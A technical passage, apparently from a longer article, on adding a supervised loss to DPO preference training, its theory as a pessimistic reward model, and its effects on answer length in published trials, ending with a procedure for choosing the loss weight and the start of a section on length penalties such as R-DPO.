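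$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The preference loss reaches its minimum when *b* has no probability, however the rest is divided between *a* and *c*, as long as *a* gets some. Adding −λ log π(a) determines the division, because that term is smallest when *a* has all the probability.

To relate the example to length, let *c* be a very long answer. The lengths in the last row are invented for illustration and are not in Liu and colleagues' example.

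| | a | b | c | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 371 |
| One solution of DPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1,100 |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Length in tokens | 200 | 180 | 2,000 | |

The DPO solution triples the average length even though neither answer in the pair is long. But as in the earlier three-answer example, the loss doesn't favour a long unseen answer over a short one.

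The table also shows only what the DPO loss permits, which isn't necessarily what training does. If the model stored a separate score for each answer, gradient descent would raise *a*'s score, lower *b*'s by the same amount and leave *c*'s unchanged. The probability of *c* would then shrink. For *c* to become more probable, the answers have to share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Yan and colleagues trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the pairs. The chosen answers became more probable at first and less probable later, while the two unseen answers became more probable. The network trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, and Yan and colleagues say the effect is weaker in real language models.

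### The supervised loss as a pessimistic reward model

In the example, the pair contains no information about the reward of *c*. A reward model that scores *c* highly fits the data as well as one that scores it at zero. Liu and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst. For every candidate model they consider the reward function that makes the candidate look worst while still fitting the pairs reasonably well, and they look for the model that does best under this treatment:

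$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r} \Big\{ \eta\, \big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}(r) \Big\}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward function on the pairs, and η sets how much pessimism counts relative to fit. The baseline is a distribution of answers to compare against, which is needed because the pairs only reveal differences between rewards. A model that puts half its probability on *c* does badly here, because the worst-case reward function can give *c* a reward of zero without fitting the pair any worse. This pessimism would make the method miss *c* even if *c* were excellent.

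This looks much harder to train than DPO, but it reduces to something simple. Under certain conditions the maximum and minimum can swap places. For a fixed reward function, the best model is then the exact solution from which DPO starts, and its reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z(x). That leaves

$$\min_{r} \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}(r) \Big\}$$

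The DPO derivation also gives r(x,y) as β times the log-ratio plus β log Z(x). Substituting this cancels Z(x) once more, and the first bracket becomes −β log(π/π_ref). The reference model is fixed, so its part is a constant and drops out:

$$\min_{\pi} \Big\{ \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \Big\}$$

The result is the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on the baseline's answers, weighted by λ = ηβ. Imitating the baseline has the same effect as penalising any reward function under which some other answer would be far better than the baseline's.

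Liu and colleagues then prove a guarantee relative to any competing model, as long as the data covers that model. Coverage means that every reward function that nearly agrees with the true one on the pairs also nearly agrees with it when comparing the competing model's answers with the baseline's. The coverage coefficient is the worst-case ratio between the two errors, and it must be finite. This assumption is weaker than the one Raheja and Pochhi describe for methods like DPO, which requires coverage of every possible model. If the chosen answers are the baseline, it is roughly enough that they resemble what the competing model would write.

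The theorem then bounds, with high probability, how far the trained model's true reward can fall below the competitor's. This bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. It is larger if coverage is poor, the class of reward functions is complex, rewards span a wide range, or the competitor is far from the reference model.

The bound's numerical value is of little use. It grows roughly with the square of $e^R$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 5 and there are 60,000 pairs, about as many as in UltraFeedback's training set, the bound exceeds 55 even with a coverage coefficient of zero, while the real shortfall can't exceed 5. Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires a well-behaved class of reward functions, such as linear ones, and the proof assumes exact minimisation, whereas developers train a neural network for an epoch or two. Nor is the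 theorem's λ practical, since it is inversely proportional to the number of pairs. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by comparing results on held-out data.

The theory gives a reason to expect that imitation limits overoptimisation, meaning the pursuit of a reward into regions where the data provide no evidence about it. It also shows that the texts suitable for imitation are those the preference pairs cover.

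### When the labels come from a judge

The "true reward" in the theorem is whatever reward generated the labels. For AI-labelled pairs, that is the judge's.

Suppose a judge scores answers by their quality plus 0.002 points per token. Given two equally good answers 100 tokens apart, it prefers the longer one with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. This bias is mild, but a model that writes 300 more tokens and loses half a point of quality still scores 0.1 points higher (0.6 − 0.5). The theorem compares the trained model with every competitor that the pairs cover, including this wordier one. If the theorem holds, the trained model will score nearly as well by the judge's standard. More pairs from the same judge would tighten this guarantee without correcting the judge's bias toward length.

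The supervised loss could still reduce extrapolation to answers longer than any in the data. The judge in this example might well reject a 3,000-token answer, and a pessimistic method does not count rewards that the pairs don't support. The guarantee therefore covers extrapolation but not the judge's bias, which the developer has to correct in the labels or by penalising length.

AI judges also fit the theorem's assumptions less well than people do. The proof assumes that each label is a random draw, so when two answers are close, either one may be preferred. A judge run without randomness gives the same verdict every time, and a developer who drops contradictory verdicts removes most of the remaining close pairs.

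### What imitation does to length

The log-likelihood of an answer includes its end token, so the supervised loss trains the model to stop at the end of the answer and to continue at every earlier position. DPO raises the probability of the end token in the preferred answer and lowers it in the rejected one, and these two effects largely offset each other, but the supervised loss has no opposing effect.

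An extension of the earlier fixed-chance calculation for HH gives an idea of how much this could matter. It adds a supervised loss, summed over tokens, on the chosen answers, which average 79.6 tokens. Let $M$ be the trained model's average length, $L_c$ and $L_r$ the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\bar L_c$ the average of $L_c$. The total loss is lowest where

$$\lambda\,(M - \bar L_c) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,(L_c - L_r)\big]$$

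The left side is the pull of the supervised loss, which grows with the distance between the model's average length and that of the chosen answers. The right side is the push from DPO. Solving for $M$ gives these average lengths in tokens:

| λ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 129 | 137 |
| 0.005 | 102 | 96 |
| 0.02 | 88 | 84 |

Even a small λ removes much of the lengthening, and it stops the runaway lengthening at β = 0.05. At λ = 0.005, the smaller β now gives shorter answers because it weakens the effect of the DPO loss but not that of the supervised loss.

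The equation also limits how far the model's average answer length can exceed that of the chosen answers. When the labels favour longer answers, σ(−m) averages at most one half in this weighting, so the excess can't be more than β·(length gap)/(2λ). With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, the limit is 39 tokens for HH's gap of 3.9 tokens, and would be 350 for the gap of 35 tokens in the invented audit of AI labels. The same λ therefore restrains length far less when the labels favour longer answers more strongly.

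Like the earlier calculation, this describes an idealised model, not a real run. It does show that the supervised loss pulls answer length towards the average length of its target texts.

That average may itself be too high. If a starting model writes 300 tokens per answer and the chosen answers average 450, imitating them makes the model's answers longer, even without a preference loss. This can happen with AI-labelled pairs because their chosen answers can be long. A developer can check for this before training by comparing the lengths of the chosen answers with those of the starting model's own answers to the same prompts.

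The supervised loss limits length less effectively if truncation has removed the end tokens from some targets, even when the target lengths are right. The loss also acts only on the target texts. If the targets end at 400 tokens and the model has already written 2,000 of its own, no training example shows it how to stop from there, so it has to generalise from shorter texts.

### Choosing the text to imitate

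Chosen answers are the most convenient target for the supervised loss. DPO already computes their log-probabilities, so the loss adds almost no computation, and the pairs cover them by construction, which satisfies the condition in Liu and colleagues' theory. However, the judge selected these answers, so imitating them repeats its preference for length in a second loss.

Imitating the chosen answers also limits the model to their quality. Yin and colleagues distinguish tasks with a verifiable best answer, such as writing code that passes all its tests, from tasks where a better answer than the chosen one may exist, such as making code faster. They argue that SFT is enough for the first kind, while DPO may find something better than the chosen answer for the second. Like Liu and colleagues, they give an example with three answers and one pair, but they point out that the unseen answer might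 be the best of the three. Similarly, if the best reply to a question is two sentences long and both answers in the pair are a page long, a supervised loss on the chosen one makes the two-sentence reply less likely.

A developer could also apply the supervised loss to separate demonstrations that the AI judge did not choose, either by writing or selecting answers of a suitable length or by reusing the SFT data. This is the only one of the usual targets whose length the developer can set independently of both the labels and the starting model. It requires extra computation for every batch. If the demonstrations answer different prompts from those in the pairs, they also do less to keep the chosen answers probable, and the theory's coverage condition may fail. InstructGPT's pretraining term is an extreme case, since training on ordinary web text can preserve general knowledge but gives the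 model few examples of where a chat answer should end.

The third option is to have the starting model answer the prompts once and use its answers as targets. Apart from a constant, the supervised loss is then the divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is zero at the start of training and grows as the model moves away from the starting model. The loss teaches the model nothing new and keeps it close to its original behaviour, including the length of its answers. This seems the natural choice if the starting model's answers are about the right length and the chosen ones are too long. Liu and colleagues mention this option but use chosen answers in their experiments. Because the loss penalises every change, the model also keeps more of whatever faults preference training was meant to remove.

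If the developer has just fine-tuned the starting model on the chosen answers, the model's own outputs already resemble them, and a supervised loss on either mainly keeps the model close to its starting point. The choice between the two matters most when another model wrote the pairs.

### What λ means when the loss is summed or averaged

The log-likelihood in the combined loss is a sum over tokens. Many implementations of supervised fine-tuning average over tokens instead, which reduces the effect of a given λ by a factor of several hundred. If the average is over the tokens of one answer, a weight of λ on the average is equivalent to a weight of λ/|y| on the sum.

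A useful way to compare settings is to ask when the supervised push on the chosen answer equals the push from DPO. That happens when β·σ(−m) = λ, or

$$m = \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda} - 1\right)$$

with λ converted to its summed equivalent. At smaller margins DPO's push is the stronger one. At larger margins the supervised loss takes over quickly, because, as Yuan and colleagues note, DPO's weight shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-m}$.

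| Setting | Summed equivalent of λ | Pushes equal at margin | Gap between log-ratios at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.005 summed, β = 0.1 | 0.005 | 2.9 | 29 |
| λ = 0.03 averaged over 300 tokens, β = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 460 |
| λ = 0.03 summed, β = 0.01 | 0.03 | never | – |

In the top row, the supervised loss pushes harder than DPO once the model's implied probability that the chosen answer wins reaches 95%. In the middle row this happens at 99%, which requires the log-ratios to move 460 apart. For two answers of 300 tokens each, that means an average shift of about 0.77 per token in opposite directions. This is a very large change, so the supervised loss probably stays the weaker push on most pairs throughout training. The bottom row uses the same λ and β but sums the supervised loss, which makes its push at least three times as strong as DPO's at every margin.

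Averaging the loss within each answer also gives more weight to the tokens of short answers, including their end tokens, while a summed loss weights every token equally. Suppose half the targets have 100 tokens and half have 500, and the model can't tell from the prompt which length is called for. If it has the same chance of stopping after every token, the summed loss leads to an average length of 300 tokens, which matches the data, and the averaged loss leads to 167. The difference disappears if the prompts make the right length clear. Some code divides by the total number of tokens in the batch instead, which keeps every token's weight equal and only rescales λ.

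Averaging the supervised loss over each answer's tokens also weakens its push on longer answers. With λ = 0.03 and β = 0.01, the supervised and DPO losses push equally hard at a margin of 3.5 for a chosen answer of 100 tokens and at 5.8 for one of 1,000. In length-normalised DPO, which also divides by length, the lengths cancel and the balance depends on λ/β again.

Formulas that mix the two losses with weights adding up to one can mislead for the same reason. Yin and colleagues multiply the DPO loss by α and the supervised loss by 1 − α, where α is the model's typical probability per token on the chosen answer. They write that the total becomes approximately the DPO loss as α approaches one, but DPO's push also contains the factor β. With both losses summed, β = 0.1 and α = 0.95, the DPO push at a margin of zero is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0475 and the supervised push is 0.05, so the supervised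 loss is still slightly stronger with only a twentieth of the nominal weight.

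## Setting the weight, and what the supervised loss has done in trials

Trials of the supervised loss give mixed results on length. Lu and colleagues compared token counts with and without it. Answers were shorter with it in all four comparisons, and win rates were usually lower. Two other groups published win rates but not lengths. Those win rates suggest that the loss lengthened answers in one trial and shortened them in the other. Published values of λ are hard to compare because the same value can make the supervised loss very weak in one run and dominant in another.

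### Token counts with and without the supervised loss

Lu and colleagues used DPO plus a supervised loss on the chosen answers as one of the baselines for SamPO, and called the combination common practice. They trained two models on UltraFeedback for three epochs at β = 0.1 and measured answers on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | Training | Average answer (tokens) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
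|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B | None | 262 | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Tulu2-13B | DPO | 372 | 10.7% | 15.0% |
| Tulu2-13B | DPO plus supervised loss | 308 | 7.7% | 13.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 421 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 422 | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | DPO plus supervised loss | 380 | 20.2% | 20.6% |

On Tulu2-13B, the supervised loss removed 64 of the 110 tokens that DPO added. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, where DPO had barely changed the length, it made answers 42 tokens shorter than with DPO alone. Lu and colleagues also list an iterative version of DPO, which updates the reference model during training and gave answers of 400 and 403 tokens. Plain DPO is the fairer comparison because it differs from the combined method only in the supervised loss. Comparing with iterative DPO would exaggerate the effect on Tulu2-13B (92 tokens) and understate it on Llama3-8B-Instruct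 (23 tokens).

These differences in length are probably real. Lu and colleagues also tested a Tulu2-13B model that another group had trained with DPO, and its answers averaged 382 tokens, 10 more than those of their own model. Three random seeds of an iterative SamPO run on Llama3-8B-Instruct gave 372, 377 and 378 tokens. Neither comparison directly measures the noise in the supervised runs, but gaps of 64 and 42 tokens are much larger than either spread.

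The loss of quality is less certain. The drop from 15.0% on Tulu2-13B could be noise, because the other group's DPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 13.7%, almost the same as the combined method's 13.5%. The drop on Llama3-8B-Instruct is larger and leaves the model slightly worse than it was before training. UltraFeedback's answers come from models that are mostly older than Llama 3, and imitating those answers may have made a well-trained chat model write worse.

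It is also unclear how strong the supervised loss was in these runs. Lu and colleagues give its weight as 1.0, but its strength also depends on whether their code summed the loss over tokens or averaged it. At the start of training, its push on the chosen answer would have been 20 times as strong as DPO's if summed, or one-fifteenth as strong if averaged over answers of about 300 tokens. The trial shows that adding the loss can shorten answers, but it is little help in choosing the weight.

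They also trained the small Pythia-2.8B model on the two human-labelled datasets, HH and TL;DR. Here the win rate is the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's.

| Dataset | β | DPO: tokens | DPO: win rate | DPO plus supervised loss: tokens | DPO plus supervised loss: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.05 | 250 | 74.5% | 41 | 86.1% |
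| TL;DR | 0.5 | 54 | 61.0% | 41 | 45.7% |

Plain DPO's answers on HH were nearly all running into the 256-token cap, so the large drop in length seems to come mainly from the supervised loss restoring the model's ability to stop. This fits the idea that the supervised loss trains the end token without an opposing push. The 41-token average is harder to explain, because chosen answers in HH average about 80 tokens and a supervised loss should pull answers towards that length, not below it. Part of the difference may arise because Lu and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely next token, which can give shorter answers than sampling.

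GPT-4's verdicts on HH are also an unreliable measure of quality. Another method in the same comparison, SimPO, produced answers averaging 15 tokens and still won 79% of the time. In one example Lu and colleagues describe, the dataset's preferred answer offers to send some links, while the SimPO model just replies "Sure!" They conclude that GPT-4 favoured oversimplified answers on HH, so the combined method's 86% may be partly due to brevity.

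On TL;DR, the supervised loss brought summaries to 41 tokens, close to the 38-token average of the chosen ones. But the win rate fell to 45.7%, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the supervised loss had cancelled the benefit of preference training and left the model no better than the SFT model. This is easier to explain if the code summed the loss over tokens, because the supervised push would then have started at four times DPO's. If the code averaged the loss, the push would have started at about a tenth of DPO's, and the result would be surprising.

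### Other methods that contain a supervised loss

Several related methods include imitation of the chosen answer in their loss, and the models trained with them produce answers of widely varying length. These methods include CPO, SLiC-HF and ORPO, described earlier, and RRHF (2023), which ranks several answers by their average log-probability per token and also trains on the best one. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports token counts on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, for models trained with many different losses.

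| Training | From an SFT model: tokens | From an SFT model: win rate | From an instruction-tuned model: tokens | From an instruction-tuned model: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,254 | 9.9% | 580 | 37.6% |
| DPO | 921 | 38.5% | 533 | 54.0% |
| CPO | 1,588 | 36.0% | 631 | 52.1% |
| RRHF | 1,506 | 26.0% | 506 | 41.9% |
| ORPO | 594 | 17.3% | 540 | 44.6% |
| SLiC-HF | 556 | 13.1% | 575 | 42.8% |

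When training started from the SFT model, CPO and RRHF gave the longest answers in the table, and ORPO and SLiC-HF the shortest. When it started from the instruction-tuned model, the five trained models differed much less in length, with CPO again the longest. DPO shortened answers in both cases, so preference optimisation doesn't always lengthen them.

The win rates that Yuan and colleagues report for CPO are also consistent with this. Starting from a Llama-3-8B SFT model, CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (24.6% against 21.9%) but a lower length-controlled one (22.3% against 24.3%), as one would expect if its answers were longer.

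All four methods also change or replace the DPO loss, so these results can't isolate the effect of the supervised loss. They are still evidence against a general rule that training with a supervised loss keeps answers short.

### Two trials without token counts

Liu and colleagues, who named the combined method RPO, tested it on two series of Zephyr models and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. In the series trained on UltraFeedback, they used a weight of 0.005. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.27% with DPO to 21.01% with RPO, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.15% to 23.28%.

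Shorter answers are an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because cutting length should usually lower the raw win rate relative to the length-controlled one. The raw rate was 3.9 points below the length-controlled rate with DPO but only 2.3 points below it with RPO. The gap could have narrowed because RPO's answers were somewhat longer or because length had less influence on the verdicts for this model, so the win rates don't establish whether RPO's answers were longer or shorter.

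Yuan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chat data, trained it on UltraFeedback, and tried five values of λ (0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) for a supervised loss on the chosen answers. They give results for the best value, 0.03:

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Pairs with the chosen answer more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.9% | 24.3% | 55.9% |
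| DPO plus supervised loss, λ = 0.03 | 21.9% | 26.1% | 56.3% |

The raw win rate stayed the same and the length-controlled win rate rose, so the gap widened from 2.4 to 4.2 points. This is consistent with the answers becoming shorter and slightly better. The last column is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, without subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities. The supervised loss barely changed this share.

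Even the 1.8-point improvement is doubtful, because Yuan and colleagues chose the best λ on AlpacaEval 2 and then reported the score on the same benchmark. A win rate near 25% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the five settings were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise of that size, we would still expect the best score to be about 1.7 points above their average. The runs share prompts, which reduces the noise in their differences, but choosing the best λ this way could still explain much of the gain.

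Both trials used UltraFeedback and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the data alone don't explain why the two patterns differ. The difference might come from the weights or from chance. A sweep over λ with everything else fixed, and token counts reported for every value, would show directly whether the weights are responsible. None of these trials did that. Lu and colleagues counted tokens at a single weight, and Yuan and colleagues varied the weight without publishing lengths.

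### Published weights are hard to compare

Yuan and colleagues write their supervised loss as a sum over the whole answer, but the sizes of the losses imply that the code averaged it over tokens. They report that at λ = 0.5 the DPO loss and the weighted supervised loss were about equal at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, so the supervised loss must have been about 1.4 before weighting. This is a plausible average per token, and at that average the sum over a 300-token answer would be around 400.

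They stopped the sweep at 0.5 because they didn't want the supervised loss to become the dominant signal. But the size of a loss doesn't determine how hard it pushes on the model. With β = 0.01, the value in their comparison of DPO with their own method, DPO's push on the chosen answer starts at 0.005. A weight of 0.5, averaged over 300 tokens, gives a supervised push of about 0.0017, a third of DPO's. At the best weight, 0.03, it is a fiftieth. The supervised loss therefore started out weaker than DPO at every setting in the sweep, so the sweep didn't test what happens when it starts out stronger.

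The ratio of the two pushes at the start of training makes different trials easier to compare:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda_{\text{sum}}}{\beta/2}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{sum}}$ is the weight after conversion to a summed loss. The table assumes answers of 300 tokens:

| Trial | β | λ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, best value | 0.01 | 0.03, averaged | 0.02 |
| Yuan and colleagues, highest value | 0.01 | 0.5, averaged | 0.33 |
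| Lu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.07 if averaged, 20 if summed |
| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | 0.5 | 0.5, with both losses averaged | 2 |

Two trials use a weight of 0.5, but ρ is six times as large in one as in the other. This is partly because *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also averages the DPO loss, so the number of tokens cancels out.

The weight also varies across earlier recipes. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, gave an averaged supervised loss a weight of 1. Meta used 0.2 for Llama 3 (2024), with β = 0.1. NVIDIA searched between 0.00001 and 0.001 for Nemotron-4 340B (2024), with β well below 0.01. These weights are not competing estimates of one ideal number.

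Llama 3's developers also left special formatting tokens, including the one that ends an answer, out of the DPO loss, because including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. In a recipe like this, the supervised loss may be the only term that directly teaches the model when to stop, if it includes the end token.

### What else the loss changes

Developers often add the supervised loss to preserve abilities, and the best evidence for this comes from maths. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Llama 2 70B Chat initially solved 55.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. One round of DPO raised this to 61.8%, or to 73.1% with the supervised loss added. In each pair, the chosen solution had the right final answer and the rejected one had a wrong answer, so the chosen solutions were a much more reliable target for imitation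 than a judge's favourite among four chat answers.

With AI-labelled chat pairs, the effect of the supervised loss depends on the model. Lu and colleagues found that adding it to DPO raised the score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, from 51.8 to 65.8 for Llama3-8B-Instruct but only from 43.2 to 44.4 for Tulu2-13B. Llama3-8B-Instruct's average over five benchmarks rose by 2.5 points, but all of that gain came from IFEval. Its maths score stayed the same, and the other three fell by about half a point each.

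Shorter answers alone probably don't explain the higher IFEval score, although some IFEval prompts do limit the length of the answer. Lu and colleagues trained a Llama3-8B-Instruct model with an explicit length penalty, and it wrote answers of almost the same length (377 tokens against 380) but scored only 46.8.

The supervised loss can also be strong without protecting every ability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 549 pairs about company filings, with λ and β both set to 0.5. At these settings, the supervised push on the chosen answer is at least as strong as DPO's at every margin. The study trained eight models with different random seeds and compared them with the starting model on three tasks that require an exact output format:

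| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 |
| Writing a tool call in JSON | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 |
| Choosing one of five labels for a query | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 |

Over 96% of the growth in the margin came from the rejected answers, whose probability per token fell by a factor of about a million. A supervised loss on the chosen answers does not directly limit how improbable the rejected ones become, and it trains the model only on the kinds of text found in the chosen answers. The pairs included no examples of the labelling task, and the model's performance fell most on that task.

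All eight models used the supervised loss, so we can't tell from the study whether the loss reduced the damage, increased it or had no effect. The result is still relevant to length because in 378 of the 549 pairs, the chosen answer was an analysis of about 200 words and the rejected one was a shortened version of about 90 words with the figures removed. When the models were asked for a label, their format errors were mostly invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", rather than the long analyses they would have written if they had simply copied the style of the chosen answers everywhere.

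These format errors were rare early in training, reached 19.6% of answers around a margin of 3, and fell to 10.6% by the end, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising. Testing only the final model would have missed the peak. Scoring can also mislead. Accuracy on the extraction task appeared to fall to 61.6% partway through training, but the models had mostly changed how they wrote section names, using "1" for "Item 1" or the reverse. Accuracy was 98.8% when both forms were accepted.

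Preference training often improves some abilities and worsens others, whatever effect the supervised loss has. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting large open models for legal, tax and news work. After the first DPO stage, results improved by 9.1% on multilingual tasks and 5.1% on reasoning, relative to the scores before that stage, but fell by 2.9% on coding and 3.3% on writing. A developer who sees similar declines after training with a supervised loss needs to compare the results with a run without it before attributing the declines to λ.

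The most consistent drawback in the trials is weaker preference learning. The TL;DR model lost its whole advantage over the SFT model, and both of the larger models that Lu and colleagues trained had lower raw win rates with the supervised loss. Some of the drop in raw win rate is desirable, because a judge that favours length will score shorter answers lower. If the length-controlled win rate also falls, as it did for Llama3-8B-Instruct, that is better evidence that the model has learned less from the pairs.

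Copying of style is harder to demonstrate. The supervised loss rewards every feature of the chosen text, including opening phrases, headings and closing offers of help, even when the rejected answer has the same features and DPO would largely ignore them. A developer can check for copying by counting these features in the chosen answers and in the model's answers before and after training. If the model has moved towards the chosen answers on features that the rejected answers share, imitation is the likely cause.

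### A procedure for choosing λ

Before training, the developer needs to check whether the code sums or averages the supervised loss, and whether that loss includes the end token. Logging both losses on one batch helps, because a supervised loss around 1 means the code averages and one in the hundreds means it sums. The developer also needs to compare the length of the target texts with that of the starting model's answers.

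The developer next does two runs at the ends of the range, one with DPO alone and one with only the supervised loss on the same target texts. The supervised run shows roughly what length a very large λ would produce. If its answers are too long, no value of λ will make them short enough, and the developer needs shorter targets or a direct penalty on length.

The values in between can follow a grid of ρ rather than λ. For β = 0.1 and answers of 300 tokens, the grid works out as follows:

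| ρ | λ for a summed loss | λ for a loss averaged over each answer | Margin at which the pushes are equal | Implied chance that the chosen answer wins at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 0.03 | 0.0015 | 0.45 | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 15 | 0 | 50% |

Both columns of λ change in proportion to β. With β = 0.01, for example, a ρ of 0.1 corresponds to an averaged λ of 0.15. The grid is only a way of spacing the runs. The best ρ will depend on the data, since labels that are more biased towards long answers need a larger λ to limit length.

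Everything else should stay fixed, including β, because changing β also changes ρ and how far DPO moves the model. Short pilot runs can rule out settings that fail badly, but they understate the supervised loss's effect, because its influence relative to the DPO loss grows during training. The final comparison therefore needs full runs.

Tuning λ also requires the model that the developer plans to release. For their first DPO stage, Chen and colleagues used a small model in place of the large one to search for the best mixture of training data. The mixture that worked best on the small model would have done worse on the large one than a mixture they had picked by hand. They were choosing data rather than λ, but a weight tuned on a small model could also fail to transfer.

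Here is an invented sweep, for a starting model that writes 300 tokens per answer and chosen answers that average 360:

| | DPO alone | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | Supervised loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 470 | 445 | 405 | 380 | 362 |
| Answers cut off | 3% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Change in log-probability of held-out chosen answers, per token | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
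| Held-out pairs with a positive margin | 73% | 73% | 72% | 68% | 57% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 26% | 26% | 26% | 23% | 18% |
| Maths accuracy | 39% | 40% | 42% | 42% | 41% |

At ρ = 0.1, the supervised loss removes 65 of the 170 tokens that DPO added, and the win rate stays the same. Tripling the weight to 0.3 removes another 25 tokens, but the model learns less from the pairs and the win rate drops by 3 points. The developer would probably choose 0.1. At that weight, answers are still 105 tokens longer than the starting model's. Training with the supervised loss alone also makes them 62 tokens longer, so getting closer to 300 tokens would require different target texts.

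The developer should choose λ by a rule set before seeing the results, such as the smallest λ that keeps the average answer below 410 tokens without lowering the length-controlled win rate by more than 2 points. Each important task should have its own minimum score, because an average can hide a large loss on one task. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, which penalises weak results more than an ordinary average does. However, one of the three tasks in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* lost 30 points of accuracy, while the geometric mean across the three would fall by 13 points and the ordinary average by 11.

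The prompts used to choose λ should be separate from those used in the final evaluation, to avoid the selection problem in the sweep by Yuan and colleagues. Running two or three seeds of both the chosen setting and DPO alone will show whether the difference between them is larger than the noise. The margin should always be measured at the same numerical precision. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the average margin was about 7 with the compressed weights used in training and about 3 with the same adapters on the uncompressed model.

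One λ for the whole dataset may not be enough. If the chosen answers to coding prompts have passed tests while those to chat prompts are padded, a larger weight on the coding pairs would preserve the good solutions without teaching the model to pad its chat answers. Separate weights add a setting to tune for each kind of data, so they make sense mainly when the sweep shows that different tasks need clearly different weights.

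These signs help to tell whether the weight is off:

| Measurement | λ is probably too small | λ is probably too large |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Close to that of DPO alone | Close to that of the supervised loss alone |
| Log-probability of chosen answers | Keeps falling on held-out pairs | Rises on training pairs but falls on held-out ones |
| Held-out pairs with a positive margin | As many as with DPO alone | Hardly more than with the supervised loss alone |
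| Length-controlled win rate | No different from DPO alone | Falls each time λ goes up |
| The answers themselves | Run on, repeat or hit the token limit | Reuse openings and layouts from the chosen answers |

None of these signs is conclusive on its own. If the answers are as long as those from DPO alone, λ may be too small, or the target texts may be just as long. In the second case, raising λ would weaken the preference learning without shortening the answers.

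## Controlling length directly, alone or with a supervised loss

A supervised loss pulls answers towards the length of its target texts, so it doesn't help if those texts are too long. Other methods control length within the preference loss, either by adding a penalty for every token or by changing how the loss sums over tokens. Most of these methods shorten answers, but their effect on quality varies with the starting model and how strongly the method is applied.

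### A penalty on every token: R-DPO

Park and colleagues start from the penalised objective behind DPO and subtract α from the reward for every token in the answer:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\,] \; - \; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The exact solution is the one from the DPO derivation, with r(x,y) − α|y| in place of r(x,y). Solving it for the reward gives

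$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula, Z(x) cancels as before, but the length term stays because the two answers usually differ in length. With $m$ for the ordinary DPO margin, the loss of R-DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)\big]$$

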